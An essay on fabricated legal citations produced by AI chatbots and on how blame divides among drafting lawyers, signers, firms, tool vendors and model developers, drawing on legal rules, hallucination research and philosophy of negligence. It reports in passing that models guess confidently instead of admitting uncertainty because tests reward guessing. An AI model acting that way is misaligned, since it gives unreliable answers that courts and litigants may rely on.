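# Careless and Deliberate Citation of Fabricated Legal Authorities, and Who Should Bear the Blame

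## How fabricated authorities reach a court and who is involved

A fabricated legal authority is a nonexistent case, statute or other source of law that someone cites to a court. These were rare until people began to draft legal papers with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models produce citations to decisions that no judge made, and both lawyers and people representing themselves (pro se litigants) have filed them. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving false AI output, 1,264 of them from 2026.

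*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found in court records that some lawyers caught citing fabricated authorities plead lack of time. People disagree about how much that should excuse them. Knowingly filing false law is a familiar wrong, but it is less clear whether a lawyer who failed to check deserves the same judgment, or how much of the blame belongs to the lawyer's firm, the company that sold the AI tool and the company that trained the underlying model.

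### Why courts depend on citations

In a common-law system, such as that of England or the United States, a reference to an earlier decision can point to part of the law itself, whereas in most fields a reference points to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes this as a difference between practical and theoretical authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which a court made it give good reason to think it correct, and practical authority if it partly determines what the law is. Common-law precedents have practical authority, so later courts must follow them, and a lower court must follow the court above it even if the earlier ruling was mistaken.

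A judge who believes a fake precedent is real might feel obliged to follow it. One of the six invented decisions that Judge Castel identified in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 was attributed to the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind him.

Judges rely on the two sides to bring them the relevant law, and the signature on a filing makes this tolerable. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as printed in the U.S. Code (2022), requires at least one lawyer of record to sign every pleading, motion and other paper, or the litigant to sign if there is no lawyer. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer can keep this promise and still be wrong about the law. But the signer's belief must be "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer who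 sincerely believes every word still breaks the promise by not making that inquiry. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means.

### Fabricated, misquoted and misdescribed

False authority comes in three kinds, and Liu and colleagues give an example of each from a real filing. A fabricated authority does not exist, like "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a pro se plaintiff in Nevada cited. An invented quotation is attributed to a real source that does not contain it. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* on the courts' "inherent power to police themselves", in a sentence that resembles the decision's language but does not appear in it. A misdescribed authority is a real source that does not support the point it is cited for. A lawyer in Pennsylvania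 cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real state decision, for a rule it does not contain, that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory words and where they came from.

Statutes can also be fabricated or miscited. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI systems on legal tasks, gives the examples of a citation to Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles, and a citation to Article 1062 for joint marital debts when that article governs joint marital property.

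Some kinds of fabrication are harder to catch than others. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a cited authority does not exist. Catching an invented quotation requires searching the text of the case. Catching a misdescription requires reading and understanding the case, and the error can be slight. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, imagine a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" that cites the federal appeal rule looks correct. The rule is real and sets 30 days for ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph gives 60 when a federal agency is a party.

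Whether an authority is misdescribed or nonexistent matters for blame as well as for detection. A misdescribed authority may come from someone who read the case, since lawyers have always stretched precedents and an honest reader can get a case wrong. But nobody can have read a nonexistent case, and its presence in a brief is close to proof that nobody tried. Misdescription is also common. Demir counts 933 matters in the tracker in which someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

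### How a model produces a citation

A language model is first trained to fit the statistical patterns in an enormous body of text. Legal citations follow a regular form, with two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page, a court and a year, so a model learns that form easily. But the volume and page of a particular case are arbitrary, like a person's birthday, and a model cannot infer them from patterns.

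Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why this leads to confident falsehoods even if the training text contains no errors. They take a model fresh from its first stage of training and use it as a classifier, sorting plausible statements into valid and false according to how probable the model makes them. They then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

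Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate when it classifies an even mix of valid and false statements. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to false plausible statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually little at this stage. For arbitrary facts the ratio is tiny, because each right answer has many wrong alternatives. So the share of the model's output that is false is at least about twice its misclassification rate. A simpler version applies to facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur just once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

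Kalai and colleagues write about birthdays and dissertation titles, but their argument also applies to case law, where a few landmark decisions appear very often and most hardly appear at all. Later training reduces the errors but does not eliminate them, partly because models score better on the usual tests by guessing than by answering "I don't know".

Newer models do not always produce fewer false citations. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations. Roughly a quarter were false in early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% in the best GPT-4o release of 2024, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1. These rates are minimums because they count only nonexistent cases and names that do not match their citations. Changes in what the models cite may matter as much as the rates. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous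 cases, while later models cite more cases per document and more obscure ones, which are more useful to a lawyer and harder to check.

### What retrieval adds

Commercial legal research tools usually add a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation. The tool first searches a database of real cases and statutes for documents that resemble the question. It then gives the model their text along with the question, and the model answers from both. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam. A model without retrieval may produce any realistic year when asked for the date of an obscure decision, whereas a model with the case record in its prompt can copy the year from it.

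Having the model search a legal database before it writes should remove many outright fabrications, since its citations can then come from documents that exist. It does less to prevent other errors. The search finds text that looks similar to the query, and that text may come from the wrong jurisdiction or from a decision that a higher court has since overruled. Even when the search finds a good document, the model can misread it, or apply a general rule that was common in its training data instead of the exception stated in the document. Sometimes the database holds no answer because the question is new.

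Models often choose a wrong answer when no correct one is available. Demir gave six models passages from court opinions with a list of possible holdings, removed the correct holding from 1,670 items, and offered "none of these" as an option. Depending on the model, they still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

In an example that combines several of these faults, Magesh and colleagues asked a version of Lexis+ AI that LexisNexis has since replaced for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case and attributed it to him, probably because the search matched "judge" and "Luther", one of the plaintiff's names. All the links in such an answer work, even though the answer is false. Retrieval thus replaces some fabricated authorities with real ones that are misdescribed, which Magesh and colleagues consider potentially more dangerous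 because they are harder to spot. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### From developer to judge

Several people and companies handle a brief, or the tools behind it, before a judge relies on it.

The model developer trains the underlying model and never sees the brief. It can measure how often the model invents cases, as Liu and colleagues did from outside, and can train it to decline to answer more often. The tool vendor builds a legal product, often on another company's model. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, for example, appeared to run on OpenAI's GPT-4 when Magesh and colleagues tested it. A vendor with its own database can block any citation that matches no document in it, but automatically checking whether a case supports the sentence that cites it is much harder.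 If the drafter uses an ordinary chatbot, there is no separate tool vendor and there may be no legal database.

The drafter knows where each citation came from and only has to open the case to check it, so the drafter is in the best position to catch a fabrication. In *Mata*, the drafter worked from ChatGPT's excerpts and never had the full text of any invented decision, though he knew of free websites where he could look up a case by its citation. The lawyer who signs may be someone else, as in *Mata*, where a colleague of more than twenty-five years read the paper for flow and grammar but opened none of the cases. That colleague could have asked how the drafter did the research, or looked up two or three of the decisions himself.

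The supervising firm chooses the databases, the training and the routine its lawyers follow before filing. The firm in *Mata* had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so its lawyer tried a chatbot. Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

Local counsel is a lawyer admitted in the court's district who files alongside an outside lawyer. The outside lawyer does most of the work, so local counsel may have had little part in the research and little time with the finished brief, but can still look up a citation as easily as anyone. The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1983 made some allowance for these limits. It wrote, without software in mind, that a reasonable inquiry may depend on how much time the signer had and on whether the signer relied on another member of the bar.

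The opponent has the strongest motive to check the citations. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks after the filing that they could not find most of the cases. The judge is the last person who can catch a fake, either by searching for the decision or by asking the court that supposedly issued it. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that one of the *Mata* cases was not authentic. If the judge also misses a fake, it can end up in a ruling, and Demir notes that the documented cases now include judges' own orders.

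Citations take more work to check after a filing leaves the drafter. A drafter who cannot find a case can drop it, while an opponent or a law clerk has to be confident that it doesn't exist. A pro se litigant both drafts and signs the filing, without a firm's support and usually without a subscription to a commercial database.

### Degrees of fault, and five lawyers

Blame also depends on what a person knew. The standard American definitions of knowledge come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes. The code does not govern sanctions for court filings, but judges, including Castel, borrow from criminal law when they decide what a lawyer knew.

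The highest level of fault is intent, where the lawyer aims to pass off a fake case as real. Next is knowledge, where the lawyer knows the case is fake, whatever the aim. Conscious avoidance means suspecting that the case is fake and choosing not to find out. Under the Code, a lawyer who is aware of a high probability that the case is fake is treated as knowing that it is, unless the lawyer actually believes the case is real. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the case is fake. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. For both, the Code requires a gross departure from proper conduct, while ordinary civil negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care. A lawyer who took reasonable care and was still wrong is not at fault.

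Now suppose that five lawyers file the same brief with the same three fake cases.

Lawyer A invents them. This is intent, and it needs no AI. (A lawyer who learns the night before the deadline that a chatbot made the cases up, and files them regardless, has knowledge, even if deceiving the judge was never the point.)

Lawyer B suspects that the cases are fake and does not check them. Whether this is conscious avoidance depends on how strong the suspicion is. The test Castel applied requires that B be aware of a high probability that the cases are fake and deliberately fail to confirm it. Being "merely negligent, foolish or mistaken" is not enough. If B has only a passing doubt, B is reckless at most.

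Lawyer C knows that such tools fabricate cases and skips the check. That is reckless, provided C had the risk in mind at the time and had not heard a warning once and forgotten it. At the 6.57% fabrication rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, and if errors are independent, three citations have about an 18% chance of including a fake, and twenty have about a 74% chance. So C may have no doubts about any particular case and still have good reason to expect a fake somewhere in a long brief. This puts C closer to B than it would seem from the labels.

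Lawyer D does not know that the tools can fabricate cases. D is negligent if a reasonable lawyer would have known, and with more than two thousand recorded matters, it is getting hard to argue that a reasonable lawyer would not. Ignorance of the technology also does not excuse D for citing three cases without reading them, which would have been careless even if they had come from a colleague or a textbook.

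Lawyer E checks, but with another AI tool, which confirms all three. Whether E is at fault depends largely on the tool. The drafter in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". A lawyer who relies on that kind of answer has hardly checked. A system that searches legal databases can be more reliable. Liu and colleagues tested five models with such tools on excerpts from briefs containing planted errors, and all but the smallest found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. A checker that misses one fake in five would pass three in a row about once in 125 tries if its misses were independent. They probably are not, since a system that runs out of steps can leave several citations unchecked at once. Still, an E who used a good checker was unlucky, and might not be at fault at all if a reasonable lawyer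 could have stopped there. If a reasonable lawyer would have gone on to open the cases, E was negligent, because trying to open them would have shown that they didn't exist.

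## Whether careless citation is as blameworthy as deliberate falsification

The five lawyers described above filed the same brief, so they did roughly the same damage. In each case, the opponent pays someone to look for three decisions that don't exist, the judge loses time, and the client is left with an unsupported argument. If the judge misses the fakes, the ruling is equally bad whoever drafted the brief.

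A court could therefore make all five repay the other side's costs without deciding how bad any of them is. Blame is a separate matter, and the size of the harm is a poor guide to it. Lawyer E, who checked with a good tool and was unlucky, costs the opponent as much as lawyer A, who made the cases up. (Outside the example the harm may differ too. A has a reason to invent cases that will survive a quick search, and to resist correction later. Someone who made an honest mistake has no such reason.)

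### The case for a difference

Lawyer D did not know that AI tools can fabricate cases. The usual argument that A is worse than D goes like this:

1. How much blame a person deserves for an act depends on the quality of will behind it, meaning how much the person cares about the people it affects.
2. A files the brief in order to make the judge believe something false.
3. D wants the judge to believe something true, and thinks the cases are real.
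4. So A deserves more blame than D.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore held a version of this view in the 1990s. Simons (2015), in *Reluctant Pluralist*, quotes him as writing that negligent people act rightly in the world as they see it, and that their fault "pales before that of wrongdoers who choose to do their wrongs".

The argument works for A and D, but it relies heavily on A's aim. The lawyer who discovers the fakes the night before the deadline and files them anyway would much prefer them to be real and has no wish to fool anyone. Few people would think this lawyer much better than A, so a willingness to let the judge be wrong must add considerably to a lawyer's blame, even without an aim to deceive. Lawyer B, who suspects the cases are fake, and lawyer C, who knows that such tools fabricate, both have some of that willingness.

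Carelessness can also come from a bad will. Simons imagines Sam, who pays no attention to whether a woman consents to his advances because he is thinking only of his own pleasure. Sam never consciously disregards a risk, yet Simons considers him highly culpable. Simons calls this culpable indifference, and thinks a person is free of it if they are "trying to get it right" and fail only for lack of skill or judgment.

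That test distinguishes two versions of D. One spends a weekend with the tool, asks it for better cases and whether they are still good law, and has no idea that it can make cases up. The other pastes in the first answer without checking it, and would have done the same with a stranger's notes. Both are negligent, but only the second resembles Sam, so the result of comparing "the careless lawyer" with "the liar" depends on which D one has in mind.

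### Whether D deserves any blame

Some philosophers think that a person who was unaware of a risk deserves no blame for it. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defend this position in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), whose chapter on negligence has a part titled "Why Negligence Is Not Culpable". According to Simons in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, they would require conscious awareness of risk for every crime. Their opponents hold that a person is culpable for missing a risk they had a fair chance of noticing, even if they did not consciously choose to endanger anybody.

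Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen reach a similar conclusion through a regress argument. They start from a common view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, that a person is directly to blame for an act only if they were aware of what they were doing, under a suitable description. Someone who was unaware can be to blame only indirectly, and only if the ignorance was their own fault because they had earlier failed to do something that would have cured it. If they were ignorant at that point too, we have to look further back. The person is to blame only if the chain ends with them doing something they knew was wrong. Rosen thinks we are rarely in a position to say that it does.

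Suppose D filed the fakes because D didn't know the tool could invent cases. D didn't know because D had skipped a training session on AI, thinking it sounded like a pitch for billing software. D never did anything that seemed wrong to D at the time. If Rosen is right, D was foolish and unlucky but not blameworthy.

George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) replies to this way of thinking, which Sher says treats consciousness as a searchlight and holds people responsible only for what is in the beam. In one of his cases, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute and forgets the dog. Most people blame her, although she never chose to endanger it. Sher's explanation is that she had the evidence she needed and missed it because of attitudes and traits that make her the person she is. D could be like her. Reports of fabricated citations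 have been hard for a lawyer to avoid, and perhaps D missed them because D skims everything. The obvious objection is that D didn't choose to be someone who skims.

*Minding Negligence* tries to answer the sceptics on their own terms by defining criminal negligence by a mental state the person actually had, rather than one they should have had. On this account, negligence remains less culpable than the higher grades of fault.

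Moore himself later came round to thinking that negligence sometimes deserves blame, though without finding any single reason why. In *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011), he and Heidi Hurd go through five possible grounds:

- The person could have noticed the risk and didn't use that capacity.
- A defect of character explains why they didn't notice.
- They are to blame for having acquired that defect, or for not getting rid of it.
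- They made poor use of the reasoning capacities that make them who they are (which is close to Sher's view).
- They chose to break a rule about a known precaution.

Moore and Hurd conclude that each of these justifies blame in some cases but not all. Whether the first four apply to D depends on details of D's life. A lawyer who slips up once after a night at the hospital, for example, may have no relevant defect of character.

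The fifth applies to almost any lawyer who files a fake. Lawyers learn early to read a case before they cite it, and D knowingly broke that rule. D had no idea of this particular danger, but the rule exists partly because nobody can list in advance all the ways a citation might be wrong. So even someone who insists on a conscious choice can find one here. They can still say the choice was minor, because D thought the worst that could happen was a wrong page number or an overruled case.

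Hurd has since become more sceptical. In *The Innocence of Negligence* (2016), she rejects every argument she considers for the blameworthiness of negligence, and concludes that civil liability for it is really a kind of strict liability, or liability without fault. She leaves open whether it might still be fair to shift losses onto the people who caused them, "however innocently". If it is, D could owe the opponent money without deserving any blame. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me?*, points out that scepticism about negligence is usually about criminal punishment and only sometimes extends to civil liability. Sanctions on lawyers fall between the two, since they include public reprimands, which express blame, as well as orders to repay costs, which needn't.

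The sceptics also have trouble with lawyers who half-know about the risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes occurrent beliefs, which a person is consciously thinking, from dispositional beliefs, which they would recall if prompted. Many lawyers would readily tell a colleague who asked that chatbots make up cases, yet not think of it while rushing to finish a brief late at night. If blame requires conscious thought, these lawyers are no more to blame than someone who had never heard of the problem, which seems hard to accept.

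### What the signer tells the court

D seems honest so far, because D believes the cases are real. But D also tells the court something about D's own work. This suggests an argument for treating carelessness as a form of dishonesty:

1. By signing, a lawyer tells the court that they made a reasonable inquiry.
2. A lawyer who opened none of the cases did not make one.
3. That lawyer knows that they opened none of the cases.
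4. So the lawyer knowingly gives the court a false assurance, whatever they believe about the cases.

Someone who cites a nonexistent case may sincerely believe it is real, but they can hardly be mistaken about whether they read it ten minutes ago. Their assurance that they read it also matters in itself, because judges rely on it.

The argument fits B and C well, because both know they skipped a check they had reason to make. It doesn't fit E, who did make an inquiry and can honestly say so, provided the checking tool was decent. It may not fit D either, for two reasons. D may be one of the many lawyers who, as Richmond observes, sign without thinking, and may not realise that a signature asserts anything. The court still receives a false assurance, but D isn't lying. D may also sincerely think that asking the tool counts as a reasonable inquiry. In that case D is mistaken about what is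 reasonable but hasn't misled anyone on purpose.

One way to tell whether a lawyer knew the signature on a filing was misleading is to imagine the judge asking, "Have you read these cases?" A lawyer who could answer "No, I used a research tool" without embarrassment probably thought the inquiry was adequate, while one who would be embarrassed to say so knew that the signature implied more than was true.

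Even when a careless lawyer's assurance that he checked a citation is a lie, it's a smaller lie than inventing a precedent. Compare two mechanics who sign the same safety form, one without looking at the car and the other after seeing that the brakes have failed. Both are dishonest, but only the second knows the car is unsafe. The false-assurance argument shows that much of what lawyers call carelessness includes a dishonest act, but not that the act is as bad as deliberate falsification.

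Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) offers another way to describe these lawyers. Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, from the bullshitter, who says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true. He thinks bullshitting damages respect for truth more than lying does.

C is a good match. C knows the tool sometimes makes up citations and puts one in because the sentence needs it. B is a weaker match because B suspects what the truth is and avoids it, which is closer to what the liar does.

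Whether a lawyer who trusted the tool is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense depends on the kind of trust. If D would have dropped the cases at once on hearing they were fake, D cared about the truth and relied on the wrong source for it, as people do when they believe a bad textbook. But if D would have relied on anything that produced a citation in the right format, D hardly trusted the tool at all. Frankfurt objects that careless talkers aren't even trying to get things right, and Simons uses almost the same test for culpable indifference.

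### Choosing not to find out

Courts have dealt with people like B since the nineteenth century. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He testified that a stranger had paid him $100 to drive it and that he hadn't known what was inside. The appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing drugs, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge.

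*Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (Husak and Callender, 1994) examines that claim without endorsing it. Husak and Callender count someone as wilfully ignorant of a fact if they suspect it for good reason, could find out by quick, reliable and ordinary means, and stay ignorant because they want a defence in case they get caught. B clearly meets the first two conditions, since looking up a case takes about a minute. The third depends on why B didn't look. Husak and Callender say that laziness isn't enough, so B was reckless if simply tired, but wilfully ignorant if B thought "as long as I don't look, I can say I didn't know".

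Unlike the *Model Penal Code*, they don't require B to think the case is probably fake. They imagine a stranger who offers tourists money to carry suitcases home. He tells them that all but one of the suitcases are empty, but won't say which one isn't. With three tourists, each can think that their own suitcase is probably harmless, yet all three still seem wilfully ignorant. Similarly, suppose a chatbot gives B three cases, a colleague warns that one of them is invented, and B picks one and files it unchecked. The chance that it's fake is only one in three, but that doesn't seem to make B any less blameworthy.

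Husak and Callender find only one explicit argument that B is as culpable as someone who knows. It comes from a criminal law textbook by Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce, who write that no honest person would avoid the truth for fear of learning that their plan was illegal. Husak and Callender reply that this argument shows B is dishonest, but dishonest people aren't all equally culpable. They suspend judgment, and expect that some wilfully ignorant people are less culpable than knowing ones, some equally culpable and some more.

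Their main reason for leniency is that in drug cases usually only a courier, who has a minor part in the scheme, can stay ignorant. That reason doesn't apply to B, who decides what goes into the brief, though it might apply to local counsel who signs an outside lawyer's work.

In *Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch (2019) drops the condition about motive and requires only that a person has serious suspicions and deliberately fails to take reasonably available steps to settle them. Someone who meant to check but forgot or got distracted doesn't qualify. A tired B who consciously decides not to look probably does, since Sarch favours counting people who know they are keeping themselves ignorant, even if ignorance isn't their goal.

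Sarch also argues that B should be compared with a lawyer who is exactly like B, with the same client and the same deadline, except that this lawyer knows the cases are fake. Being as culpable as *some* knowing offender is not enough. Suppose a domineering boss bullies his secretary into knowingly helping with a fraud. She deserves little blame. If matching her culpability were enough, a slightly careless accountant could count as a knowing fraudster.

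Even then, Sarch doesn't think B is always as blameworthy as the knowing lawyer. The version he defends, which Webster quotes in full in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, applies only if the ignorance involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself". *Knowledge by Any Other Name* divides the test into two stages. First the person foresees the risk, knows they could investigate without undue harm, and decides not to. Later they act recklessly. The culpability of the decision and the act together is supposed to equal that of acting knowingly.

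At ten o'clock B suspects the cases are fabricated and has a legal database open in another tab, but decides not to check. B files at eleven. B has no good excuse for not checking, so B probably satisfies Sarch's test. B would have a much better excuse if the database had been down and filing late would have lost the client the case.

C is harder to place, because C knows the general risk but has no particular suspicion. Sarch argues in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* that some egregious reckless ignorance should also count as knowledge, partly because lawyers and accountants have incentives not to learn about their clients' frauds. In the book he makes this case for people who repeatedly and recklessly keep themselves ignorant. That could cover C after forty briefs filed this way, but not after one. Sarch doubts that mere negligence could ever be equivalent to knowledge, so his argument does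 not extend to D. He also denies that culpable ignorance alone can substitute for purpose. So B might be as blameworthy as the lawyer who knowingly files fakes, but not as blameworthy as A, who sets out to deceive.

Yaffe (2018) goes further than Sarch. He thinks knowledge matters to culpability because it shows how much weight a person gives to other people's interests, and he uses a simple formal model to argue that failing to inquire shows exactly the same disregard as acting knowingly.

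A rough calculation of a similar kind shows when the two might come close. Let *b* be what a lawyer gains by filing a fake case instead of finding a real one, *H* the harm to others, and *w* the weight the lawyer gives to that harm. A self-interested lawyer who knowingly files the fake must have *w* < *b*/*H*. Now take a lawyer who thinks there is a probability *p* that the case is fake, and who would drop it if a check showed that it was. Skipping a check that costs *c* saves *c* for certain and, with probability *p*, also brings the gain *b* and the harm *H*. So this lawyer skips the check only if

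$$w < \frac{b}{H} + \frac{c}{pH}$$

Suppose citing a fake case saves an hour of research and checking a citation takes a minute. A lawyer who knowingly cites a fake values the whole harm to the court and the parties at less than 60 minutes of their own time. If B skips the check despite thinking there is a 50% chance that the case is fake, B values the harm at less than 62 minutes. If C skips it and goes by GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, the limit is about 75 minutes. A lawyer who puts the chance at one in a thousand could value the harm at almost 18 hours and still skip the check.

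When checking takes this little effort, a lawyer who really suspects a citation is fake but files it unchecked shows nearly as little concern for others as one who knows it is fake. The calculation doesn't apply to D, who didn't think there was a risk. It also assumes that lying to a judge is bad only because of the harm that follows. Anyone who thinks deceit is wrong in itself will think the knowing lawyer deserves more blame than the calculation implies.

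B might answer that lawyers keep themselves ignorant all the time. Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) describes how criminal defence lawyers rarely ask a client "Did you do it?" They ask what evidence the police might have, and cut the client off if a confession seems to be coming, to preserve deniability. Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that a lawyer can be justified in cultivating ignorance about whether a client is telling the truth, and that chosen ignorance is culpable only when the choice is unjustified. The defence lawyer can at least say that not knowing makes it possible to put the client's story forward in good conscience. Not knowing whether a precedent exists helps nobody in that way, and B's ignorance protects only B.

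None of this means that B acted with knowledge. Husak and Callender insist that even if B is as blameworthy as someone who knew, a court that punishes B under a rule requiring knowledge is reasoning by analogy, much like a court that convicts a failed assassin of murder because he is no better than a successful one.

### Luck

Two more lawyers, F and G, each take three cases from the same chatbot without opening any of them. F's cases are real and G's are fake. G has to face an angry judge, while nobody notices F's carelessness. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate, about 82 of every 100 lawyers who did this would get only real cases, as F did.

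Alexander and Ferzan would blame them equally. As Walen explains their position, people control their choices but not the results once they have created a risk, so resulting harm shouldn't affect punishment. Husak and Callender write in passing that "it is perverse to fault someone for being unlucky".

Thomas Nagel, who with Bernard Williams made moral luck a standard topic in the 1970s, thought that ordinary judgments don't work this way. He gave the example of a driver who hasn't had his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and he can't stop, but only for slight negligence if no child appears, even though he did the same thing in both cases. Williams added that even a faultless driver who kills a child should feel something that a bystander would not. Similarly, G has to apologise to a judge and correct the record, while F doesn't, but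 it doesn't follow that G is a worse lawyer.

How much luck matters depends partly on which act a person is blamed for. The philosopher Holly Smith describes a view on which culpably ignorant people are to blame for letting themselves become ignorant, but not for what they then do unwittingly. On that view, F and G are equally blameworthy, because both failed to check. *In Defense of Moderation* argues that such people are also to blame, to some degree, for the later act. G is then to blame for more than F, because G put false law before a court and F didn't.

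The false-assurance argument suggests that F and G are equally blameworthy after all. Both told the court they had made an inquiry that they hadn't made, and F's statement was still false even though the cases turned out to exist. A judge still has reasons to treat them differently, because F caused no one any loss and there is rarely evidence that a lawyer skipped the check unless a case turns out to be fake. But those reasons concern compensation and proof rather than blame.

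If luck shouldn't affect blame, the number of fakes in a brief isn't a good measure of blame. Suppose one lawyer files twenty unchecked citations and another files three, and each brief contains one fake. The harm may be the same, but the first lawyer took about four times the risk, and deserves more blame if both knew the tool could fabricate citations.

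## Theories of how to divide responsibility among several contributors

The lawyers compared so far each worked alone. Suppose an associate drafts a brief with a vendor's AI tool, a partner signs it without opening any of the cited cases, and one case turns out to be fake. The opponent spends $10,000 dealing with it. The associate, the partner, the firm, the vendor and the model developer could all have done something to prevent this, and each can blame the others.

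Asking who is responsible can mean asking how much blame each of them deserves, or asking who should pay the $10,000. The payments have to add up to $10,000, because the opponent shouldn't collect more than it lost. Blame has no fixed total. Michael Zimmerman, one of the philosophers behind the regress argument about ignorance, pointed out in the 1980s that talk of "sharing" responsibility suggests there is only so much to go around, so that each person's portion shrinks as more people join in. He thought this was a mistake. If the partner deserves severe blame for signing an unread brief, learning that the vendor sold a bad tool doesn't make the partner's conduct any better. (It would help the partner if the vendor had promised that the tool confirmed every citation. But that is because of what the partner then had reason to believe, not because the vendor has used up some of the blame.)

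Suppose the associate and the partner together cause a $10,000 loss, and each scores eight out of ten for blame. A court that divides the loss by fault charges each of them $5,000. If the associate had worked alone, he would have owed the full $10,000, but his blame score would still have been eight. So when a court or a group of mock jurors assigns someone 50% of the fault, the percentage measures how that person's fault compares with the others', not how badly the person behaved. Fines work more like blame, since a judge can fine five lawyers and the fines don't have to add up to anyone's loss.

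### Many hands

So many officials contribute to decisions in modern government that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this "the problem of many hands." He asks whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group.

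*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains that several familiar excuses fail under these questions. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If the partner were excused because another partner would have signed the brief just as blindly, the other partner would be excused for the same reason, and nobody would be responsible.

Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. For Thompson, failing to foresee that a particular associate would file a fake citation does not excuse a managing partner who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when a firm gives its associates a chatbot, a short deadline and no routine for checking. People who claim they had no choice usually mean that they didn't choose their options. An associate with a midnight deadline may have been unable to get more time, but could have cited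 five cases and read them instead of citing twenty.

Thompson admits that this approach has a limit, because the harm done by a large organisation can exceed anything its members did individually. He proposes making particular people responsible in advance for the design of the process, so that everyone knows whom to blame if nobody fixes it. That means involving more people, but giving them more definite duties. A similar arrangement would be useful in litigation. When unchecked AI citations turned up in filings for the company Lexos, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ordered all five lawyers listed on the signature blocks to explain why it should not sanction them.

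### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

With many hands there are too many candidates for blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, worried in 2004 that there might be none. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict.
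3. So there are errors for which it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible.

One of his examples is an elevator that learns from traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Similarly, nobody at a model developer decides that the model should invent a particular case, and nobody could have predicted the case's name.

A chatbot's made-up case doesn't harm the court until somebody files it. Matthias considers a "trivial solution", in which a human expert verifies the machine's output and takes responsibility for it. He rejects it for his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because the program is meant for places without an expert. More generally, he thinks supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than the operator or works too fast to follow. A lawyer with a legal database has neither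 problem, so there is no responsibility gap when a lawyer files a fake case. A pro se litigant who can't tell what a case stands for is closer to Matthias's example of a place without an expert.

Matthias also remarks that if an expert could supervise every machine, nobody would need the machines. This is too strong for legal drafting, where a lawyer who reads every cited case still saves time on the writing. But checking uses up part of the time saved, so lawyers have a standing temptation to skip it.

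*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed for failures over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, these people absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading indirect one and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring it than to flying by hand. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped, only to come back whenever a pilot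 correctly lowered the nose.

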